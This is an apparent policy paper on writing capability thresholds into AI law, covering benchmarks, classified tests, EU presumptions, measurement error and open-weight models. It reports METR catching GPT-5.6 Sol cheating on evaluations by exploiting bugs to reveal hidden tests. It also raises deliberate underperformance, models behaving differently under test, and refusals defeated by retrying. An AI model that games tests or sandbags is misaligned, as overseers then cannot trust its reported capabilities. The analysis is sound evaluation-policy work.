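Hassabis wanted the body to update the assessments, perhaps quarterly at first, and retire tests that had become too easy. It would initially develop tests with the leading companies and later write its own, keeping the questions private so that developers could not train their models on them. Developers would at first submit frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass it before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Models below the frontier would be exempt.

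This arrangement avoids writing test scores into a statute that takes years to amend, but it leaves the most important choice, which benchmarks to use, to the body. Hassabis wanted the benchmarks to keep pace with AI's evolving capabilities, which suggests a threshold that rises with the best models. The assessments would look for specific dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. If the benchmarks that decide coverage measure only general ability, a specialised model that could help make biological weapons might never be assessed for that danger. The statute should therefore require the list of benchmarks to include tests for named dangers as well as general ability.

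If the list changes quarterly, a developer might also begin training a model under one threshold and finish under another. To avoid this, the body could apply the list in force when the developer notifies it of a planned model, with an exception for urgent dangers.

Hassabis expected the label "Frontier Lab" to carry prestige, which would encourage developers to aim for high scores. That might work while the scheme was voluntary. Once failing the assessment could keep a model off the market, a developer just above the threshold would have a strong reason to score just below it. Keeping the test questions private would do little to prevent this, because a model can underperform on questions its developer has never seen.

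### Keeping the tests secret

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, leaves both the tests and the threshold to national security officials. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs several agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and to determine when a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the determination after consulting other officials. In a statute, this might become:

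> A covered model is one that the Director designates after classified tests of its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

The designation depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. Developers can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies, though the order sets no deadline for an answer. Taking part is voluntary, but the order creates no legally enforceable rights, so it gives a developer no way to appeal against a designation.

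There is a good case for keeping some of this secret. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticised the order but accepted that publishing the benchmark could show adversaries which exploits the government can detect. She objected that smaller companies and outside researchers could not learn where the threshold was or whether officials applied it consistently. Even some people without security clearance who were building a model might not know.

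The secrecy soon went beyond the test questions. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House said it had completed the framework by its August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. De Mooy (2026) argued in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the process rested on pressure as well as consent, citing the government's use of an export control order that shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. In December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. He named no sources for this, so it is weaker evidence than the order's text, but if he is right, the review has worked more like a licensing system than the order suggests.

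De Mooy proposed a compromise based on export controls. For decades the government has published measurable thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. AI officials could do the same, publishing a compute or capability threshold so that developers know when to expect a review, but keeping the test questions secret. This would preserve most of the security benefit, because an adversary learns little from knowing that a model able to automate cyberattacks needs a review.

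It would not deal with the NSA director's double role. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that the same official both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It recommended that federally funded research centres assess the models, leaving the final decision with the government. The centres' staff and facilities can already handle classified work, and restrictions on outside contracts keep the centres from depending on AI developers' money.

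### Presuming capability from compute

The European Union combines a compute threshold with a capability test. The European Commission's edition of *Article 51* classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and presumes that it has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The comparison with the most advanced models, which Maldonado cited as a precedent, is in Article 3(64). An American version might read:

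> A model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a covered model unless its developer shows that the model has none of the dangerous abilities listed in the Schedule.

The presumption makes the developer responsible for producing the evidence. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the capability condition or learning that it will be met. With the notification, it can argue that its model, as an exception, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) places the burden of proof on the developer and explains that the duty to notify may arise before training ends. A regulator can therefore act on the compute figure while the capability evidence is still missing.

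Exceeding the compute threshold is enough to trigger the EU's presumption, but the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It could use this power to reach the 60-person company with a cheap and dangerous model. The company would not have to guess whether its model was covered, because the new duties would start when the regulator designated the model.

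When the Commission considers a designation, it uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* includes among these a model's number of parameters, training data and compute, and *Legal Considerations* notes that the seven criteria also include benchmark results and the number of users. The number of users has little to do with capability. It suits a law concerned with harm across a whole market, because a flaw in a popular model affects more people. It would be less useful in a law aimed at weapons, where one user may be enough to do the damage.

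A developer can rebut a presumption only if it knows what it must disprove, and the EU's standard is unclear. Maldonado describes the rebuttal as showing that a model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Under Article 52, the test is whether the model presents systemic risk. These tests seem to give different results for a model that is well behind the leaders but might still help someone make a biological weapon. But the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models. On that reading, a developer could rebut the presumption for a dangerous model simply because more capable ones had appeared. The twelve-month rule has the same weakness. A published schedule of dangerous abilities would avoid this problem.

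The guidelines give a good example of how to explain a presumption. Under the Commission's indicative test, a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. For example, a model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech is above the threshold but is not general-purpose, because it does one narrow job. A model below the threshold can still qualify if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority, but a small developer can compare its own model with the examples.

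Of the five forms, a rebuttable presumption tied to a published list of dangerous abilities seems the best basis for imposing demanding duties. A developer knows early that it may be covered, and it can rebut the presumption if its model is harmless. An expert body could maintain the tests behind the list, keeping the questions secret where necessary. A regulator would also need the power to designate models that the presumption misses. The relative threshold is more useful for light duties, such as giving the regulator early notice of models that might do something new. The presumption's weak point is the rebuttal, because a developer that tests its model badly may appear to have shown that the model is safe.

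### Who may move the threshold

Any threshold in a capability law will need changing, and the measure it uses may need replacing. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by its speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second. According to *Legal Considerations*, ordinary computers improved so fast that the Clinton administration had to raise the threshold repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and the controls were ineffective at best for several years. Officials needed the power to replace the measure as well as change the threshold.

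The European Commission has some power to update the definition. Article 51 requires it to amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks when necessary to reflect the state of the art, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes. The final version of SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute figure in its definition but not the $100 million cost test.

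A US federal agency would face more obstacles. It must normally publish a proposed rule, take and respond to public comments, publish the final rule, and then wait at least 30 to 60 days for it to take effect. The process takes several months to several years. For economically significant rules, review by the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs typically adds several months. An agency can skip some steps for "good cause", as the Bureau of Industry and Security did in October 2023 when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on selling AI chips to China. Congress can also set a deadline or shorten the comment period.

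Courts could then reject the new definition. Until 2024, they generally deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright*, so an agency's interpretation now counts only as far as it persuades the judge. *Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a dispute over electric motors. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that "small" motors included those of up to 3 horsepower, and manufacturers sued, arguing that the limit should be 1 horsepower. The department won because the court deferred to it. Today a judge would choose between the two definitions, unless Congress had authorised the department to write one.

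The same thing could happen to "frontier model". If Congress copied the May 2024 version of SB 1047 without authorising anyone to update it, a company could challenge an agency that announced how much compute now matched a 2024 model. Congress could solve that problem by explicitly allowing the agency to update the compute figure, but that might not let the agency switch to a capability test if training came to need so little compute that the figure was useless as a threshold.

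Very broad permission is open to legal challenge. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court named in 2022, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical licensing law that lets an agency update the "technical conditions" for coverage. Ten years later, the agency replaces its compute threshold with a capability test to cover a new kind of AI, and a sceptical court rules that Congress never clearly approved the expansion. The older nondelegation doctrine requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. That standard has been easy to meet. When the paper appeared, the Court had struck down statutes under it only twice, both in 1935, but some justices wanted a stricter standard.

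A careful statute can reduce all three risks. It should name the dangers that matter, expressly authorise the agency to define a covered model and to change both the threshold and the type of measurement, and list the evidence the agency must consider. Courts would then have less reason to doubt what Congress meant, though this can't guarantee how a court will rule.

Developers also need a way to challenge decisions about their own models. The EU has separate procedures for contesting a classification and a designation, and the European Commission accepts requests to reassess a designated model. An American law could require the agency to give written reasons and reply by a deadline, and could let developers appeal to a court. If the evidence were classified, the judge could see it in private and the developer could receive a summary.

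A law might force the agency to review each threshold by making it lapse after two years unless the agency renewed it on current evidence. What happens after a threshold lapses matters more than the length of the period. If nothing replaces it, an opponent of the law could remove the threshold just by delaying its renewal. SB 1047 had a safer arrangement for 2027, when its definition was due to change. The original definition would have stayed in force until the agency adopted a new one.

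### Raising the threshold or moving it both ways

Raising a capability threshold loosens the law, because fewer models reach it. A legislature could allow only increases. A small developer whose model was exempt would then know that no later decision could bring it under the rules, and an agency could not burden a company's new rivals by lowering the threshold. The supercomputer controls needed a higher threshold because they had begun to restrict ordinary products.

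But if an agency can raise the threshold and not lower it, some mistakes are hard to correct. Suppose the agency covers models that can complete a cyberattack in 50% of trials, and then learns that attackers are succeeding with models that complete one in 20%. It could not lower the threshold without new legislation. Knowing this, a cautious agency might set the first threshold far too low and then refuse to raise it. More small developers could then be regulated, even though the ban on lowering the threshold was meant to protect them.

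A threshold that can be raised or lowered fits the evidence better. The agency could raise it when defences improve, for example because software companies have fixed the flaws that models were exploiting, and lower it when an incident shows that weaker models are more dangerous than expected. The spread of a dangerous ability to many models would not by itself justify raising the threshold.

Raising the threshold and lowering it need different procedures. Raising it removes safeguards, so the agency should first publish evidence that the newly exempt models are safe enough. Lowering it may be urgent, but it puts new duties on companies that had planned around the old threshold. A statute could let the agency lower the threshold immediately in an emergency, with the old one returning after 180 days unless the agency had completed normal notice and comment. Developers newly covered during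 that period could start with reporting and testing while the agency gathered evidence for stricter requirements.

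## Measuring capability well enough for a legal duty

A capability threshold has no effect until someone tests a model and decides which side it is on. In early 2025 the Frontier Model Forum still listed this step among the open questions. It is hard because, as cases from 2026 show, the same model can land on either side of a threshold depending on choices about scoring or software that few legislators would think to make.

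### The steps of a legal test

Take the clause suggested earlier for a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. To apply it, a regulator would need to:

1. Define the ability and the level, such as success in at least half of attempts.
2. Choose the tasks, for example 100 programs with flaws that nobody has published.
3. Choose the harness, which is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions during the test, and set the amount of elicitation, which is the effort testers make to bring out the model's full ability.
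4. Run the test and record every attempt, so that nobody can repeat it until the score comes out low.
5. Work out how uncertain the score is.
6. Apply a decision rule that turns the score into a legal result.
7. Let the developer challenge that result.

The regulator should write the rules for all seven steps before anyone sees a score, because a tester who chooses the scoring method afterwards can choose the outcome. The EU's AI Act leaves most of these choices open. According to the European Commission's summary of Article 51, officials judge high-impact capabilities with technical tools and methodologies. Under a recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the tools and benchmarks should strongly predict what a model can do.

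### One model with three scores

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports results as a "50% time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It is not how long the model can keep running.

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

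| How METR scored cheating attempts | Best estimate | 95% confidence interval | Covered by a 12-hour threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None reported | Yes |

None of these methods makes a good legal rule. Scoring the attempts as failures may understate Sol's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly without the shortcut. Scoring them as successes credits it with long stretches of work it did not do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit reached 11,400 hours.

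A better rule would require the tester to close the loophole, rerun the affected tasks and treat the result as incomplete until then. The tester should also set the instructions in advance, since METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can change how often a model cheats. If the law is about hacking, the tester should review the exploits separately, because they are direct evidence of a relevant skill.

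METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. Experts often have to make such judgements, but a court would find this one hard to review, and some of the evidence came from the company being judged. METR cautioned that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

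Even without the dispute over cheating, it would have been unclear whether Sol had crossed a 12-hour threshold, because METR's standard method gives an interval of 5 to 40 hours. The interval was also wide for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR estimated at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

### Choosing the harness

The harness can matter as much as the scoring. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

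With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations, using features that OpenAI had designed. As testers varied how much Astra reasoned before acting, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. An 80% threshold would therefore cover Astra only if it were tested with the Provider Adapter harness, whatever the reasoning setting.

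ARC Prize's costs suggest that requiring developers to spend a minimum amount on each test wouldn't be a good way for a legislature to guarantee thorough elicitation. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, the one that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000, and the one that scored 17.5% cost about $38,000.

The right harness depends on the kind of threshold. A relative threshold compares models, so every model needs the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many articles, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol had used the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still far above Sol's score.

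Testing a model against an absolute threshold for a dangerous ability requires the strongest harness a capable attacker could get, since an attacker has no reason to use a neutral one. The regulator could test each model with both the developer's best harness and one built by outside experts, and count the higher score. Developers can tell testers how to use their harnesses, as OpenAI did when it gave METR a guide to setting up its coding harness. A small company may not have an elaborate harness, so the regulator should supply one instead of making the company build it.

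### Errors in the tests

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The following month, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original set in total, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Regulators should expect errors in tests of hacking or biology too, if experts can make this many mistakes in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong.

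SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, had two kinds of error that pushed scores in opposite directions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws, mostly because the automatic tests rejected correct answers. For example, one test required a function name that the instructions never mentioned.

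That comes to about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full set. If correct solutions failed on all of them, a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would score only about 84%. A law with a threshold of 85% might then cover no model that solved the problems honestly.

But some models had been trained on the answers. The problems came from public code that many developers use for training, and each frontier model OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A regulator can't assume that leaked answers and faulty tests cancel out, because the balance will differ between models.

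OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Some had tests so loose that an incomplete fix could pass. A regulator that had followed OpenAI's advice would have replaced one faulty benchmark with another.

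Tests also quickly become too easy. On the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, the top score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. In September 2026, the blogger Simon Willison reported that Astra had a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, which had come out only that March. Once several models score close to 100%, a test can no longer show which is most capable.

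A law should name the ability it regulates and let the regulator replace the test that measures it. Before a test has legal force, outside experts should check a sample of its tasks, including some that models pass and some that they fail, and publish an estimated error rate. A score within that error rate of the threshold shouldn't decide the case alone.

### From a test score to a real danger

Even a perfect test of a model's knowledge could be a poor test of how dangerous the model is. The best public evidence on this in biology is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models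 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers off.

Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Each had up to 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) did, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant.

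The trial included o3, the model that had outscored most expert virologists. Beginners with access to o3 and other leading models were no more likely to finish the core work than those without it. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

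The models may still have helped. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. More of the AI group's members also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

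The trial also turned out to be too small. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% in the internet group and 40% in the AI group, but so few people finished that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They gave participants the materials and a working laboratory, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, so skilled users might have got more out of the same models. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

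Suppose a law covers any model that at least doubles a novice's chance of completing such work. The trial's 95% interval for the core tasks runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate, so it neither shows a doubling nor rules one out. The law would therefore cover the models if the developer had to disprove a doubling, but not if the regulator had to prove one.

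Trials like this are too slow to use for deciding whether each new model can go on sale. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out while this one was still running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. Such trials are more useful for checking the quicker tests. If models that score highly on written questions give novices little help in the laboratory, the regulator has a reason to raise the threshold on the written test or replace it. The regulator would need to repeat the trial with newer models, because a result from mid-2025 can't show how much models released in late 2026 help novices.

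### Deciding when the result is uncertain

Every threshold produces two kinds of mistake. A false inclusion covers a harmless model, and a false exemption leaves out a dangerous one. Imagine 100 models, 10 of them dangerous, and a fairly good test. The regulator can set the threshold at three levels. (The numbers are invented.)

| Threshold | Dangerous models covered | False exemptions | False inclusions |
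|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Middle | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Low | 9 | 1 | 27 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle covers two more dangerous models and seven more harmless ones. This is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model is more than 3.5 times as bad as covering a harmless one. Lowering it from middle to low covers one more dangerous model and 18 more harmless ones, so missing a dangerous model would have to be more than 18 times as bad.

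If the duty is light, such as reporting, wrongly exempting a dangerous model almost certainly does more harm than wrongly covering a safe one. But a duty that delays a release for months can ruin a small company, and it deprives other people of the model, including those who would have used it to fix software flaws. A high threshold may then be better if the danger is moderate. If the danger is a pandemic or irreversible harm, even a long delay may do far less harm than a false exemption.

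At the middle threshold, the test classifies 89 of the 100 models correctly, but more than half of the covered models are harmless because dangerous models are rare in the example. A positive result should therefore usually lead to closer examination before a ban.

False inclusions do less harm if the regulator can correct them quickly. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting technically knowledgeable officials grant rapid exemptions, though they acknowledge that some errors will remain. The EU is slower, and the wait can be a large part of a model's commercial life. According to the European Commission, if officials designate a model, its developer can ask for reassessment only after six months and with new evidence.

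The decision rule should also use the confidence interval. For light duties, the law could cover a model if the upper end of its interval is above the threshold. Stronger safeguards could apply if the best estimate is above it. A long ban on release could require either that the lower end is above it or that a second kind of evidence agrees. For the gravest dangers, the law could allow a short emergency hold while testers gather more data. With a 12-hour threshold and METR's standard scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol would have triggered reporting duties and an early retest, but not yet stronger safeguards.

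If the law relies on the lower end of the interval, a developer could avoid a ban by testing less. Suppose a model solves 60% of the tasks it attempts and the threshold is 50%. With 25 tasks, the 95% interval runs from about 41% to 79%, so the lower end is below the threshold. With 400 tasks, it runs from about 55% to 65%, so even the lower end is above the threshold. The law should therefore set a minimum number of tasks.

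The developer should have the right to see the evidence and reply before a decision becomes final. An EU regulation that took effect on August 10, 2026 provides a model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, its procedures include written observations on preliminary findings and access to the file in cases that could end in a fine. A developer could use such a procedure to show that testers had used a faulty task or scored one wrongly.

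A developer that wants an exemption will challenge only the errors that raise its score. It has no reason to complain about a test like SWE-bench Verified that rejects its model's correct answers. The regulator should therefore let outside experts challenge exemptions too, under conditions that protect confidential material.

### Developers who would rather not know

Ball and Ramakrishnan raised the most serious objection to capability triggers, which is that the triggers reward developers for not investigating what their models can do. They think this would be especially harmful because the public depends on the large developers for much of what it knows about the models' risks.

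Suppose a thorough test costs $1 million, the duties for a covered model cost $20 million, and a developer thinks there is a 40% chance that its model has the dangerous ability. If only a positive test triggers the duties, testing has an expected cost of $9 million ($1 million for the test plus 40% of $20 million), while not testing costs nothing.

Legislators could require a capability test for every model above an easily checked threshold, such as one based on compute or spending. Developers above the threshold could no longer stay exempt by declining to test, but a small company with an efficient model might still fall below it. A power to designate individual models, like the EU's, partly covers this gap, but someone, such as a researcher or a customer, would still need to tell officials about the model.

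A presumption of coverage, under which a model above the screen is covered until evidence shows otherwise, gives developers a reason to test but also encourages weak tests. Not testing costs the developer $20 million, while thorough testing still has an expected cost of $9 million. The expected cost falls to $3 million with a weak test that costs the same $1 million to run but finds the ability in only a quarter of the models that have it.

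Fines for concealment or deliberately weak testing can help if they are large enough. When a weak test wrongly exempts a model, the developer saves the $20 million its duties would have cost, so the fine multiplied by the chance of discovery has to exceed $20 million to deter this. If officials discover half the cases, a fine of just over $40 million is enough. If they discover one in ten, it has to exceed $200 million. A company with $20 million in yearly revenue could never pay that, so the larger fine would do little to deter it.

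Outside testers are therefore needed most for the companies that fines deter least. A tester with no stake in the result has less reason to stop testing early. The European Commission's *Article 92* provides for fines on developers that fail to give officials access to a model, and the Commission's new regulation sets out how it will select independent experts to help evaluate one. Even good testers can be misled, since models may behave differently in tests than in use, so a low score is weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger.

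With a screen, a presumption and outside testing, a developer gains little by refusing to test for the dangers named in the law. The objection still holds for dangers that nobody has listed, because a developer might avoid open-ended research into what its model can do in case it finds something that leads to new rules. The law should make reporting such a discovery safer than hiding it, for example by waiving fines for developers that report promptly and giving them time to comply. METR considered it a good sign that OpenAI had found and shared incidents of bad behaviour by Sol, and if a law punished companies for doing so, they would soon report fewer incidents. For unlisted dangers, Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal for regular reports from the whole company is still the better tool.

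### Duties that begin before the test

Some duties must apply before test results are available, because a thief could steal a model's weights during training, and a developer may use a model internally long before releasing it. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that some dangerous abilities may have no definite level until training ends.

Early duties therefore have to depend on something the developer knows in advance, such as its planned compute or spending. A US law could use either to determine which developers must give notice and set up protection for the weights before training begins.

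The developer could run quick tests at set points during training and report any sudden jump in a listed ability. It would run the full test before first using the model widely inside the company, and again before public release if the model had changed. If legislators required the full test only before release, a dangerous model could already have been running inside the company for months.

The result should also expire. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the assumptions they depend on and to lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true, and exemptions should work the same way. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 37 points with a different harness and no further training, so a model that is properly exempt at release could cross a threshold later because someone wrote better software for it. An exemption should name the harness that testers used, and the regulator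 should order a new test when a much stronger harness becomes available.

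## Assigning duties for open, modified and foreign models

A test can show that a model has crossed a capability threshold, but the law must also specify who has to act on the result. This is easy when one company trains a model, keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access from an office in the regulator's country, because the company can test and fix the model and the regulator can fine the company. In other cases, different people hold these powers, or nobody does.

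| Case | Who can test the model | Who can fix it | Whom the law can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | Before release, the developer; afterwards, anyone with the hardware | The developer before release, nobody fully afterwards | The developer, and businesses that run the model for others |
| Another firm fine-tunes or distils the model | The firm that made the new version | The same firm | Usually both firms |
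| A product gains ability from tools or extra computing | The company that built the product | That company, or a developer that controls access to the model | Usually both |
| Model used only inside a company | The developer | The developer | The developer, if the regulator knows about the model |
| Foreign developer with no local office | The developer, or a government lab with access | The developer, until the weights are public | Local sellers, hosts and business customers |

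Drafters can assign a duty to the original developer, whoever modified the model, the business that hosts or sells it, or several of them. The choice is hardest for open-weight models, and it matters more the closer those models are in capability to the best closed ones.

### How far behind open models are

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had been an average of four months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, behind the best closed ones. That lag is well within a twelve-month rule, but the true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also noted that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often rely on outside companies to run open models, and those companies may run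 them badly.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open-weight models trail the frontier, but only for hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put two Chinese models four to seven months behind. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months before. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking even when it was new, so the four-to-seven-month range somewhat understates how far V4-Pro lags. The simulated network had no active defenders, and AISI treated simulated attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had fewer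 of them.

CAISI (2026), the federal testing centre that Maldonado wants to put in charge of defining frontier models, similarly found that GLM-5.2 performed like a four-month-old model at hacking and a six-month-old one overall. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, which suggests that open models were catching up. But in October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in hacking. AISI had also cautioned that its result could not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that two closed models made in April.

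Many of these open models fall below the current compute thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, below both the European and American thresholds. It scored 148.2 on the Capabilities Index, slightly above the 147.4 of xAI's Grok 4, which took roughly 86 times as much compute. The compute estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, the margins of error on the two scores overlap, and Kimi K2.5 was released half a year later. Still, a trigger based on the index would treat the two models almost identically, while a compute trigger covers only Grok 4.

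A neutral capability rule would cover open developers and small companies that today's thresholds and size exemptions leave out. Some of them could not carry out the duties legislators designed for closed models.

### The dispute over open release

A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still helps a little, but people with the weights can often undo it easily. AISI overcame V4-Pro's occasional refusals by trying again.

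Open models also have substantial benefits. Users can run them privately, adapt them, and rely on nobody else changing them. They can also be much cheaper. AISI put the cost of one long network attack test at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for V4-Pro. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

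In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) makes the economic case for openness, arguing that a ban would legally shield a few American companies from competition and that a $200-a-month subscription can't protect billions of devices. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, has argued that open weights discourage investment in frontier models. Stout replies that much of the cloud industry was built on Linux, which is free.

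Delangue's argument is strongest for hacking, where defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because a model that helps someone make a pathogen doesn't give everyone else an equally quick way to make and distribute a vaccine.

If a law requires the developer of every covered model to monitor its users and cut off dangerous ones, it effectively bans open release, because a developer can't do either once it has released the weights. A legislature that wants to stop the release of weights with a named dangerous ability should ban it explicitly and leave other open models alone.

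### Testing before release and staged access

A developer of an open model can test it before release as well as a developer of a closed model can. But attackers can retrain the weights once they are published, so testers should switch off the safeguards and also try some fine-tuning. If the model still lacks the listed abilities, the developer could publish the weights and would have to do little more than submit a report.

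If the model has one of the abilities, the developer could offer it only through a controlled service, or try to train the ability out and test again. The rule bans release of that model's weights until something changes. The ban would prevent little harm if equally dangerous weights were already free to download, so a regulator could consider that when deciding whether to allow release. Closed models shouldn't count in this comparison, because their developers can still guard them. The duties to test and report should remain even if the regulator allows release.

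Staged access is a milder option, in which the developer first offers the model through its own service, then perhaps gives the weights to vetted researchers and security teams, and publishes them last. Moonshot did part of this with Kimi K3, which it launched on July 16, 2026, with the weights due by July 27. A preliminary joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found the model well below the newest frontier models at hacking. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive operations in the tests. Moonshot released the weights anyway. The following month Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 to finish safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

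Eleven days is long enough for a first look but too short to repair much software. A longer stage would let defenders use the model to find flaws before attackers have it, though they would also need time to distribute the repairs. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes, which were public but had not yet reached users, into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A regulator should therefore measure the delay by when users receive the fixes. Waiting achieves much less for biological dangers, where there may be nothing to patch.

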